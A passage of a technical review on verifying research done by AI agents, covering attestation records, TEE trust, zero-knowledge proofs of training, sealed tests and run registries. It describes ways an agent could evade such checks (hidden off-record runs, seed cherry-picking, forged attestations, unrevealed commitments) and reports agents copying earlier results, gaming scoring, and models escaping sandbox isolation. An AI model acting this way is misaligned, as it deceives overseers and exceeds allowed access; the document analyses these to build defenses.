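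The designs differ in which routes they cover. *HANSARD* (2026) places recorders at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation to other agents. Each recorder numbers its events, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that an entry is missing. The paper explicitly assumes that agents act only through routes with a recorder. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, so the agent can't suppress the evidence. If there are no receipts, though, the agent may have done nothing or may have worked offline, for example by analyzing a local copy of the data.

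According to *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), coverage can be measured only against a list of expected events. A committed pipeline provides such a list. If the plan calls for three seeds and the log has two results, a result is missing. Three results would satisfy the plan, but they wouldn't rule out a fourth run.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the tool gateway in a TEE so a verifier can check that nobody disabled the recording. They leave this to future work and say their system doesn't aim for completeness.

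### Linux Foundation TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format for hardware-backed records of agents' activity. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, developed the specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The foundation announced on 25 August that it would take over governance of TRACE (Linux Foundation, 2026).

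Linux Foundation TRACE combines existing standards. It follows the roles of attester, verifier and relying party from RFC 9334 and puts all the fields in one signed envelope, the Entity Attestation Token. The project page for Linux Foundation TRACE gives an example record for a payments agent:

| Part of the record | Content in the example | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | An address that identifies the agent | SPIFFE |
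| Model | Name, version and hash of the weights | AIBOM formats |
| Hardware | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, and whether the system enforces them | |
| Data | The label "confidential" | |
| Tool calls | Hash of the transcript, and a count of three | MCP and A2A |
| Software build | Hash of the build and name of the builder | SLSA |
| Verifier's verdict | "Affirming", with the verifier's address | EAR |
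| Public entry | Link to an append-only registry | SCITT |

The record would identify the software the agent ran on and fix the transcript of its tool calls. For a committed experiment, it would also need a hash of the dataset, a separate field for the result, and a count of earlier sessions. The example has none of these, only a label for the data. If the model runs on its provider's servers, the agent's machine can't compute the hash of the model's weights and has to take it from the provider.

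Like any log of tool calls, the call count doesn't show how many analyses an agent runs inside each call. The project's reference implementation enforces policy where an agent calls tools through the common protocol MCP. If the agent has a tool that executes code, it could run 20 analyses in one call, and the count would rise by only one.

OPAQUE's claims go further than the specification. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the company's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that with general adoption "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". A record can prove what an agent did only for actions that the attested software controls. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that a valid record doesn't show that an agent's decisions were correct, safe or legal. According to the project's documentation,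 the format also doesn't protect the chip against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing.

Adoption is also hard to judge. The Linux Foundation cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but such figures include automated installations and don't show how many organizations produce or check the records. Version 0.1 is a developer preview that may still change in incompatible ways. There are also competing proposals at an early stage. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a hash-chained log with optional signatures, and *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes basing records of agents' conversations on remote attestation.

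### Should conferences require signed records?

Keita and Homan want computer science conferences to make signed records optional at first, then expected, and finally required. They think this would take three to eight years.

One objection is that researchers already have too much paperwork. Keita and Homan reply that adding a prefix to a command is about as much work as adding a logging library, and that wasted follow-up research is a far greater burden. Their reply is convincing for a single training script. For companies that won't disclose their hardware, Keita and Homan propose a minimal record with only the final metrics, timestamps, software versions and seeds. But a record without hardware data loses much of the evidence that the computation took place.

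Keita and Homan accept another objection, that determined cheats will find a way around the system, but argue that making fabrication harder is still worthwhile. The argument is strong for invented numbers, which would now require a real run or a falsified one. It is weaker for selective reporting, because a researcher can hide 19 runs without any technical skill by leaving out the prefix. Run counts are therefore most useful for people who want to be honest but forget how many variants they tried or don't think the number matters.

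Keita and Homan take most seriously the objection that a central signing server would have too much power over which results count as legitimate. In response, they propose an independent nonprofit with a public specification, and several services instead of one. They also say that reviewers should treat the records as advisory only, so that a paper without one could still be accepted. This is hard to reconcile with their final phase, in which conferences might reject papers that lack a record without reviewing them.

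Using several services would limit the power of each, but it would make runs harder to count. An agent could register ten runs with one service and ten with another, then submit a report from only one service. A reader could rely on the total only if the services shared their registers and identified researchers consistently.

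## Trust in the chip, and zero-knowledge proofs of training as an alternative

If K-Veritas ran inside a confidential virtual machine, readers would no longer have to trust the operator's kernel, but they would have to trust the chip. Trusting an attestation means trusting the manufacturer's signing keys, the firmware that starts the machine, and anyone with physical access to the hardware.

### Keys, firmware and physical access

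*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay from the first half of 2026 by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, examines all three. The author suspects that Intel and AMD keep key material for every processor they ship, which a government could order them to hand over. The author calls this speculative, and the risk matters less for a p-value than for state secrets.

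A more ordinary concern is firmware, which readers can't fully check, so they still have to trust the cloud provider to some extent. Google publishes the signed firmware of its confidential machines but not the source code. A reader can confirm that a machine started Google's firmware but can't easily find out what the firmware does. On Microsoft's Azure, the chip measures a layer of Microsoft software, which then attests to the customer's system. Microsoft has released source code for this layer, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version matches it.

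In 2025, researchers with physical access to current server chips obtained the chips' attestation keys and produced attestations that verified as genuine. Intel's security notice about this work, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position and has no plans to provide mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Ritual essay still attributed this position to both companies in 2026, and noted that firmware updates can't repair chips already in use. By then Intel had published a specification for showing who controls a machine, which works around the problem without fixing it.

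With a leaked attestation key, an experimenter could forge an attestation that names any committed image and any results file, and so "prove" p = 0.03 without running anything. A forged attestation could also defeat key release, because the hospital's broker would send its key to a program outside any TEE. The agent could then analyze the X-rays as often as it liked, and the count of runs would no longer be reliable.

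### Who holds the machine

Researchers who own their server have the access and privacy needed for a physical attack, and may also have a motive. So their attestations are weaker evidence than those of researchers who rent from a provider with no stake in the result. Large cloud companies protect their data centers with guards, biometric locks and cameras, so an attack there would probably need help from several employees who wouldn't benefit from a better result.

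Unfortunately, the chip's report doesn't show where the machine stands. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes several ways to add this information:

- Azure and Amazon sign a statement that the machine belongs to their cloud. Google does so for containers in its managed service, but in early 2026 it did not for ordinary confidential virtual machines.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, whose identifier appears in the processor's quotes. Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.
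- In a project called Proof of Cloud, people verify that a given machine is under a given provider's control. This works without the provider's signature, but checking every processor by hand is slow.

All of these depend on the party that vouches for the machine. A laboratory that endorses its own server gives readers no new evidence.

Readers could also ask for the same run on two machines, one with an Intel chip at one provider and one with an AMD chip at another. A cheat would then have to forge both attestations. The essay makes a similar argument about several operators running one job, since a single honest operator is enough to reveal that the outputs differ. But secret data can leak from each operator that holds it, so this suits public benchmarks better than patient records. Running the job twice also doubles the computing required, and it lets the agent choose between two results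 unless the plan says which one counts.

Revocation limits the damage after a key leaks. Under Intel's scheme, a factory reset gives the processor a new identifier and voids its old endorsements, so forgeries under the old identity fail when checked against current endorsements. But someone has to discover the leak first, and a reset doesn't remove the physical weakness.

Revoking a key also casts doubt on papers with genuine attestations. Suppose a key leaked in March and the provider found out in June. Readers couldn't tell a genuine attestation made in February from one forged in May with a February date, unless an independent service had timestamped the genuine one at the time.

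### What a zero-knowledge proof of training shows

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Its security depends on mathematics, so it doesn't matter who owns the server. In a proof of training, the statement is that running a specified algorithm on a committed dataset produces the committed weights.

According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the data can stay private but the training procedure can't, because the verifier's check essentially contains it. This doesn't matter for a committed experiment if its plan is public anyway. The trainer can also answer later questions about the hidden data and prove that the answers are correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which auditors request such answers after the trainer has committed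 to the data and weights. For example, a reader worried about leakage could request a proof that no test image appears in the training set.

### How a training step becomes equations

Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y = wx. Suppose w is 2, the training example has x = 3 and a correct answer of 7, and the learning rate is 0.1. One step of training gives four equations:

1. Prediction: y = wx = 2 × 3 = 6
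2. Error: e = y − 7 = −1
3. Gradient, which shows how the weight affects the error: g = ex = −3
4. New weight: w′ = w − 0.1g = 2.3

If the trainer claims a new weight of 2.4, the fourth equation fails. Changing g to −4 makes the fourth equation hold but makes the third fail. The trainer can't make both hold by changing w, x or the correct answer, because the commitments fix them.

A language model has billions of weights, so the verifier needs shortcuts. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two main ones. The first checks matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training. To check a claimed product C = AB, a verifier could pick a random vector r and compare Cr with A(Br). This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C almost always fails the comparison. The sumcheck protocol, which zkLoRA uses, applies the same idea to polynomials that represent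 the matrices. It reduces checking the whole product to a check at one random point, and commitments keep the matrices secret.

The second shortcut is for functions such as exponentials, which don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. A public table lists permitted inputs with their outputs, and the trainer proves that every pair it used appears in the table. If the numbers sᵢ stand for the pairs used, tⱼ for the table's entries, and mⱼ for how often each entry occurs, then

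Σᵢ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

The verifier picks β at random after the trainer has committed to the values. If the trainer used the values 2, 2 and 5, both sides equal 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5). A value that isn't in the table adds a term on the left with no match on the right, so the equation fails for almost every β.

Each step must also start from the weights that the previous step produced. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that combines the proofs of successive steps into a single proof, which stays at 1.63 megabytes however long the training lasts.

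### Minutes of proving for every step

Kaizen proves the training of a whole image classifier. zkLoRA proves only LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes a language model's original weights and trains small matrices added to the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving every training step of a large language model as impractical with current techniques. Despite its name, the system it presents proves the score of a finished model, not its training.

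| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step on 16 images | 10 million | 15 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 4.6 to 13.4 minutes, including commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One score on 512 tokens of text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds, after a commitment of 2.3 to 3.4 minutes | under 0.5 seconds |

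Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove each training step, so a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days to prove. With zkLoRA, fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, one at a time, would take 32 to 93 days on a single graphics processor. Several processors might share the work, but the total computation would be the same. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan contrasts Kaizen's time per step with the few percent that Laminator and PAL\*M, which Asokan helped develop, add to training in a TEE.

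The zkLLMPoT figures are the least certain in the table. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and added up the times, so they haven't shown a complete proof at that speed. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with its weights quantized to integers.

zkLLMPoT is still useful for research claims because the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions. If a developer uses a private test to pick one of 20 checkpoints, that choice won't inflate the score on the new questions. The auditor still has to count the submissions, as with any secret test. But the proof can't show what data produced the weights, so it can't support a claim that a particular training procedure caused a difference in scores.

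### Re-running a sample of steps

Rerunning some of the training takes much less compute than proving all of it. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and commits to them, and an auditor then picks intervals at random and reruns them. If the auditor checks each step with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, this is 63% for 100 false steps and over 99% for 500. The check would almost certainly catch an agent that used the wrong dataset throughout, but it would miss a single false step 99% of the time.

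The auditor also needs to know what counts as a match. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in which two Nvidia processors disagree about a short sum:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact sum is 0.002, but the A100 returns 0.0020 and the L40S returns 0. The small terms can vanish next to the large ones, depending on how a chip orders and rounds the sum. These differences grow over thousands of training steps, so two honest runs can end with different weights. The auditor therefore has to accept small differences to avoid failing honest researchers, and a cheat can hide small changes among them.

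*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) aims to make the match exact. The trainer calculates with extra digits and then rounds, which removes most differences. Where a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that two processors might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor does the same. This gave identical results on three types of Nvidia processor for an image classifier and for GPT-2. The auditor repeats the whole training run. If its final weights differ from the trainer's, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the two disagree, in about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints, and a judge has to rerun only the segment leading to that checkpoint.

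Hawkeye instead reproduces a GPU's matrix products exactly on an ordinary processor, so the trainer doesn't have to change anything. It matched every result in tests on three generations of Nvidia chips, but the tests didn't include the newer Blackwell chips. It also covers only matrix multiplication, so an auditor needs other software for the remaining operations in a training step.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) accepts inexact matches within the range of differences found between honest runs. To measure that range, the researchers run the same training on various processors and record how much the gradients differ. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay within the range, and the checks added 14.3% to the computing. OVIG doesn't try to detect cheating that leaves the gradients within the normal range. It also relies on a committee with an honest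 majority, whose members may need to see the training data, so a hospital couldn't use it for confidential records.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move the checking to the trainer's own machine. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, repeats 1% of the updates, and signs the record. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer. The record also lets a reader check whether a run used a particular example, which could reveal test data in the training set. But the signing program runs on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. This is weaker protection than a chip against an agent with administrator rights and plenty of time.

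### Nineteen runs without a proof

An agent that could throw away 19 quotes can just as well train with 20 random seeds and prove only the best run. The other 19 need no proof, so they add little to the cost. Repeating a sample of steps, or attesting the run on two makers' chips, likewise covers only the run that the agent submits. (Papers on zero-knowledge proofs also promise "completeness", but they mean that a verifier accepts every honest proof.)

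Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, point out that a trainer who picks the random seed can bias the model even while following the algorithm correctly. Their method instead proves that the final model is close to the mathematically best one. Trying more seeds then gains the trainer little, because every acceptable model is close to the same optimum. This works only for convex problems, such as logistic regression, in which every local optimum is also the best solution overall. Training a neural network is generally not a convex problem.

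For a neural network, the plan could take its seed from a random number that a third party publishes after the commitment. The agent could then no longer try many seeds and choose among them, but it could still commit to 20 plans with different learning rates and reveal only one.

Zero-knowledge proofs also fit poorly with the best control on the number of runs, withholding the data from the agent. In the systems described here, whoever computes the proof has to read the data. A hospital can send its key to an attested TEE without showing the agent any X-rays, but an agent that wanted to prove its own training would need a readable copy, which it could also analyze in private. The hospital could instead train the model and compute the proof itself. Readers could then verify which algorithm produced the weights without trusting the hospital's hardware, but they would have to trust the hospital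 about how many models it had trained.

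## What a research agent with its own compute can still run off the record

Suppose an agent trains a classifier on an attested cluster in its committed run, the measurement and policy match the commitment, and the chip's keys are safe. The agent also has an ordinary server that produces no attestations. Any work on that server that bears on the experiment is an off-record run. The attested evidence would be the same whether the server sat idle or ran for a month.

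Much of this work, such as finding a bug in the training script, is harmless. It does harm when the agent learns how the test will come out and uses that knowledge to decide what to commit to or publish. Human researchers have long had the same opportunity. *How to Crack Pre-registration* describes "infinite re-experimenting", in which a researcher repeats a registered study until it succeeds. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* warns that researchers may register a plan after they know the results, and that this fraud is easy to conceal.

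### Public, withheld and future data

What the agent can learn on its second machine depends mainly on whether the data are public. If they are, it can run the whole pipeline there and know the p-value before it publishes a hash. A timestamp shows when the agent committed, but not when it first looked at the data.

If a custodian withholds the data, as the hospital does with its X-rays, the second machine can use only the custodian's answers, which the custodian can count. Data that don't exist yet are safer still, for example data from patients who fall ill next month or from a mathematics contest that nobody has written.

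| Off-record work | Public data | Withheld data | Data that don't exist yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying analyses before committing | The agent can pick one that it knows will succeed | It has only the answers to counted queries | It has nothing to try them on |
| Searching for a favorable seed | It can pick the seed with the best test score | It can pick a seed that does well on its own data | It can pick a seed that does well on its own data |
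| Filing several commitments and revealing one | It has no need to, because it already knows the results | It can hide failures unless someone counts commitments | It can hide failures unless someone counts commitments |
| Writing earlier results into the code | It can include the answers to the test | It can include only what its queries revealed | It has no results to include |
| Knowing the test data from training | Likely for well-known benchmarks | Possible if a copy was ever public | Impossible |

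The last column assumes that somebody other than the agent produces the data. If the data come from a simulation, or from a language model as in the experiments Vaccaro discusses, the agent could generate 20 datasets in private and present one as new. One remedy is to seed the generator with a random number that a third party publishes after the commitment. The agent can still study how the generator behaves in general, but it can't have seen that dataset before committing.

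### Tests that stay sealed until the method is frozen

Several benchmarks from 2026 let an agent work freely and then test the finished method on data it has never seen. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for particle physics. An agent gets a public dataset, web access and up to 7.5 hours to write an analysis, such as a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass. The organizers then freeze the program and rerun it offline on 10 to 40 simulated datasets, which they call sealed worlds. The true values and the detector's behavior differ between worlds.

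This design deals with an agent that already knows the answer. Any language model's training data will have included the real Higgs boson's mass, about 125 GeV, but that figure is wrong in a sealed world where the mass is 115 GeV. An analysis tuned too closely to the public dataset also fails, because its results are biased toward that dataset's value.

An agent with a second cluster could spend a month refining its analysis before it submits. This would be better research, because the agent could practice only on the public dataset and its own simulations, and any improvement would have to carry over to worlds it hadn't seen. Repeated submissions are a greater concern. In nine sessions on the Higgs mass task, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49% of the score of an expert's analysis, and its best session reached 89%. Novák and colleagues offer to score new programs on the sealed worlds on request.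 If a developer had nine programs scored and published only the best result, readers would need to know the number of requests.

In Wang, Song and colleagues' *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), an agent writes a program to control a simulated car or robot, for example. It may test the program in 128 training episodes, which a server runs and counts. Another 16 validation cases and 32 final test cases stay hidden on the server. After the agent finishes, the server picks the version that does best on the validation cases and scores it on the test cases, so the agent gets no feedback from either set.

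The limit of 128 covers only episodes run on the server. The environments come from standard software packages, so an agent with its own compute could practice elsewhere. That would spoil a comparison of how quickly agents learn from limited experience, though the final score would still be a fair measure of the program.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further and didn't tell its agents that a final test existed. Four agents spent 104 hours training a small language model to do well on six development tasks. The researchers then scored the model on six related hidden tasks, some of them from later periods. For instance, the development suite used mathematics contests from early 2025, and the hidden suite used contests from November 2025 onward. The agents' model scored 66.1 on the development tasks and 46.7 on the hidden tasks, against 66.4 and 48.0 for the version its original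 developer had released. Chance could explain both differences, so most of the improvement carried over.

However, much of the hidden suite came from published benchmarks, so the researchers concealed which test they would use, not the questions. They removed benchmark questions from the training data, but that safeguard works only inside their system, and an agent with a second machine could have trained on any benchmark it suspected. Writing the questions after the commitment would prevent this, and it is easier to check when a question was written than what a model was trained on.

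A sealed test also stops being held out once its results guide a revision. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) counts those results as feedback and requires new held-out data for the revised method.

### The best of 20 seeds

A sealed test doesn't fully solve the problem of seeds. The random seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Suppose the agent's new training procedure makes no difference, and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 points. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ, the expected value of the best of n is

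E[best of n] = μ + σ · n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and the integral runs over all values of z. For n = 20, the factor after σ is 1.867, so the best score is expected to be about 0.93 points above the mean.

| Seeds tried | Expected gain if σ = 0.5 | Chance of a gain of at least 1 point if σ = 0.5 | Expected gain if σ = 2 |
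|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 11% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 90% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | Almost 100% | 6.5 |

The agent can try many seeds on its ordinary server, put the best one in the committed settings and repeat that run in a TEE. If both machines round numbers the same way, the attested run gives the same inflated score. The gain rises slowly after the first few seeds, so the agent wouldn't need much compute to get most of it.

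Half a point is a modest assumption. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where agents fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model, most standard deviations between seeds were one to three points, and one was 6.9. These are rough estimates from three seeds each. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the training seed produced about twice as much variation as the error usually quoted for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

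A lucky seed can also produce a model that is better. Part of the spread in scores between seeds comes from luck on particular test questions and disappears on new ones, but the rest comes from real differences between the trained models and persists. A fresh test could therefore confirm that the agent's classifier is good even though the new procedure contributed nothing. Supporting a claim about the procedure requires seeds that the agent did not choose.

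Public randomness takes the choice away. A randomness beacon is a service that publishes an unpredictable number at regular intervals. The agent commits to a rule for deriving its seeds, such as

seed_j = H(c ‖ ρ ‖ j), for j = 1 to 5

where c is the hash of the commitment and ρ is the first beacon value after a stated time. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) uses the same idea to check paid training jobs. The seed comes from the latest block of a blockchain, so a model trained in advance fails the check and the trainer has to start again.

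If the plan also requires the agent to report the average over all five seeds, luck adds nothing to the expected score, and the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.22 points. But as soon as the beacon publishes ρ, the agent can still preview the average by training all five models on its own server. If the average is low, the agent can report a crash, abandon the attested run and file a new commitment. Random seeds therefore need a registry that tracks abandoned commitments.

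An honest agent can do much of this without a beacon. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' study noticed that their best scores tended to be lucky and evaluated 23 leading candidates again. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, by 0.4 points on average across all 23. That was enough to affect the headline. The highest single score of the campaign was 66.9, above the 66.4 of the developer's own model, while the model the team submitted averaged 66.1 over three evaluations. (These repetitions varied the evaluation and not the training, so they understate how much a fresh training run might change.)

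*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) makes such checks a condition for reporting a result. Its agent designs control programs for spacecraft. The search can be optimistic, but the system then retrains the best version with new seeds, and an improvement counts only if it exceeds the measured noise between seeds. Readers who don't trust the operator would want the new seeds to come from a randomness beacon.

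The same arithmetic applies when a custodian limits queries to a withheld test set. If the agent may submit five equally good models instead of 20, the best score's expected gain from luck falls from 1.87 standard deviations to 1.16. An agent that adjusts each model based on previous answers can gain more than that, so the custodian should combine the limit with a correction like STAR's alpha-investing.

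### Several commitments, one revealed

An agent could file commitments to 20 different plans, wait for the results and open only the one that worked. Unless someone counts the commitments, the 19 left unopened could go unnoticed.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) addresses a closely related problem. Its protocol, NoCherry, is for someone who wants to vouch for a private dataset, such as a secret benchmark, by disclosing a random sample. The holder commits to the hash of every item and registers the commitment with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public beacon publishes the number that determines which items the holder must reveal.

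Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are faulty and the beacon picks 100. The sample misses all ten with a probability of 0.35. If the holder secretly registers five slightly different versions of the commitment, each gets its own draw, and the chance that at least one draw misses every faulty item is

1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ ≈ 0.88

To prevent this, the holder and the reader agree on a name for the audit in advance. An honest server accepts only one commitment under each name, and the reader demands a signed receipt from every server on an agreed list, so one honest server on the list is enough to rule out a second commitment. After the draw, the reader also asks the servers what they registered. An audit without full disclosure counts as failed, so a holder who dislikes the draw can't pretend it never happened.

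A registry of experiments could work the same way, listing each plan's name and commitment time and showing a missing result as a failure. Readers could then correct for every committed plan, including those the agent never opened. PeQES enforces a single run inside its enclave, and showing missing results as failures would do something similar for experiments on other machines.

Honest researchers will sometimes fail an audit under a rule this strict. In one set of tests with deliberate delays, 126 of 140 submissions reached all three servers in time. The other 14 did not, but at least one server had already accepted the commitment in each case, so an honest holder would have failed the audit. Waiting for a later beacon value would give submissions more time to arrive.

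The larger weakness is that anyone can create a new signing key for free, and each new key brings a new set of names. Karamuk and colleagues leave identity to whoever runs the system, and in their planned benchmark each institution gets one invited account. A company can start any number of agents, so a registry of experiments would have to count commitments by company rather than by agent. The servers also don't publish a common transparency log, and if every server on the list colluded with the holder, they could backdate a commitment or omit one.

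Even a perfect registry counts only the plans filed with it, so an agent can try 20 analyses of public data on its own server, file one plan, and have a registry count of one.

### Earlier results inside the committed code

The agent can also bring output from off-record work into the attested run. Anyone who read the source code would notice a result typed into the script, but would find it harder to judge where a file of model weights or a table of stored values came from.

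Agents have taken such shortcuts without an elaborate plan. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that couldn't generate the synthetic data its task required, so it searched the file system, found folders from five earlier runs and copied about 6 MB of their results into its own workspace. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares two agents that built software for processing Quran recitations, one of which memorized the rows that determined its score. The paper recommends using held-out tests and preventing information from passing from one run to the next.

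Network isolation closes those routes while the committed program runs. If the container has no internet connection and no shared disk, it can use only the committed files and the data the custodian releases. But isolation doesn't affect what the agent put into the files beforehand. To address that, someone has to discard the trained weights and train the frozen method again from a published starting point, preferably with seeds the agent didn't choose.

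Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Agentic Scientist* with an agent that improved a program for training a language model to solve mathematics problems. The agent never had the test set. After the search, the researchers trained a new model with the best program from each run and tested it over five seeds. The best validation accuracy during the search was 71.9%, and the best test accuracy afterwards was 68.0%. The original program also scored lower on the test set (47.8%, against 52.7% on validation), so the drop doesn't mean that the search had inflated the result. The improvement was about 20 points on both sets. Retraining did reveal that one search had ended with settings so aggressive that training sometimes broke down.

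Settings and design choices survive retraining, and they can carry information about the evaluation. In another of Lange and colleagues' experiments, an agent designed a way to train an optimization algorithm. The resulting algorithm included a mechanism that could never activate during its own training, which lasted only 50 rounds. The agent presumably kept the mechanism because it helped on the 2,000-round robot task that the researchers used to rank its designs. The algorithm still matched or beat a standard method on five of seven robot tasks that the search hadn't used, so what it gained from the search was partly general. The researchers ran this check after the agent raised the question of transfer in its draft, although they recommend fixing such tests before the search begins.

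The committed program also shouldn't contain the code that scores it. In two of three runs with another agent, the program answered each question several times and took a majority vote, although the original scoring allowed one attempt. This raised the validation score without improving the training. The automatic checks missed it, and the researchers found it only by reading the programs. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the evaluator outside the agents' reach.

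### Accounting for all of the agent's compute

An agent could rule out off-record runs by showing readers that its recorded runs account for every hour on every machine it has. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this approach, called compute accounting, for a developer that wants to prove it did not train a model above some size. The developer gets all its workloads verified and shows that together they use the full capacity of its data centers.

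In the campaign run by Zhou and colleagues, every use of the graphics processors went through one command that recorded it. The 500 recorded jobs used 3,086 of the 3,315 available processor-hours, leaving 229. A typical reinforcement-learning job lasted 1.6 hours. If such a job fills eight processors, the unused time had room for 17 more, or for almost 14,000 analyses that take one processor a minute each. Nothing suggests that the agents hid any work. But even with 93% of the time accounted for, the record limits only how many large runs could have gone unrecorded, and is little help in ruling out small analyses such as a t-test, which takes a laptop less than a second.

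Chips can also be occupied without doing useful work. The processors in that campaign were computing for only about 75% of the available hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 times as many. An auditor who accepts that much uncertainty could miss a second run half as large as the first.

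Accounting also covers only machines that the auditor knows about. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total compute twice a year, based on billing records and usage logs. The reports would give

compute = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

A journal could use such figures to check whether a laboratory had bought far more compute than its paper describes. The figures would not include compute from a provider that doesn't report or from a server in the laboratory's basement.

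Unknown machines have to be found in other ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspections, supplier documents and satellite images, but acknowledges that these could miss a well-hidden site. These methods are also meant for large data centers. A single desktop graphics card can handle twenty runs of a small classifier, and it would not show up in satellite images.

An auditor also cannot assume that an agent uses only the machines its operator assigned to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under evaluation got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An operator could give an honest and complete account of its own cluster and still miss work that its agent did elsewhere.

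Compute accounting is most useful for experiments that need a lot of compute. If one training run takes a month on a thousand processors, 19 hidden repetitions would be hard to pay for and conceal. For experiments that need little compute, making hidden runs useless is better than trying to find them.

### When off-record exploration does no harm

Many researchers would object to treating unrecorded work as a problem. Science needs exploration, and most of it consists of failed attempts that nobody writes up. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* accepts that exploratory research requires some freedom. The danger is that a researcher may present an exploratory finding as if it had been predicted. Registering the plan before collecting or accessing the data distinguishes predicted findings from exploratory ones.

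Pilot studies before a PeQES survey and work on STAR's exploration data are harmless for the same reason, which probability theory makes exact. Let A be the analysis the agent commits to, chosen after any amount of private work, and let D be data that are independent of that work. If there is no real effect to find, a valid test satisfies

P(p(a, D) ≤ 0.05) ≤ 0.05 for every possible analysis a

The bound holds for each analysis separately, so it also holds for whichever one the agent chose, no matter how many it tried beforehand. Readers don't need a record of those earlier analyses to interpret the final p-value.

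Exploration also makes a significant result more believable. Suppose that 1% of an agent's untested ideas are correct, and that a fresh test detects a real effect 80% of the time. If the agent tests ideas at random, only about 14% of its significant results will be real. If private exploration first removes enough bad ideas that 10% of the rest are correct, the figure rises to 64%. Requiring agents to record every attempt might discourage this exploration, and it would leave readers with thousands of failed runs to sort through.

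But the argument holds only if the agent files one commitment for each fresh test and publishes the result whatever it is. If a company's agents run 1,000 fresh tests of worthless ideas, about 50 will succeed by chance, and a reader who sees only those 50 will be badly misled. The registry has to count these tests even if nobody counts the exploration. The new data must also be independent of the old, because a shared fault, such as a badly recorded measurement, can produce the same false pattern in both.

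Some questions can't be tested on newly collected data, such as how hospitals coped with COVID-19 in 2020. If a custodian has withheld part of the records from the start, as with STAR's validation data, that part can still serve as a fresh test. If all the records have been public for years, no hardware or registry can show that an agent hadn't already tried its analysis on them. The agent can still publish its finding, but should present it as exploratory.
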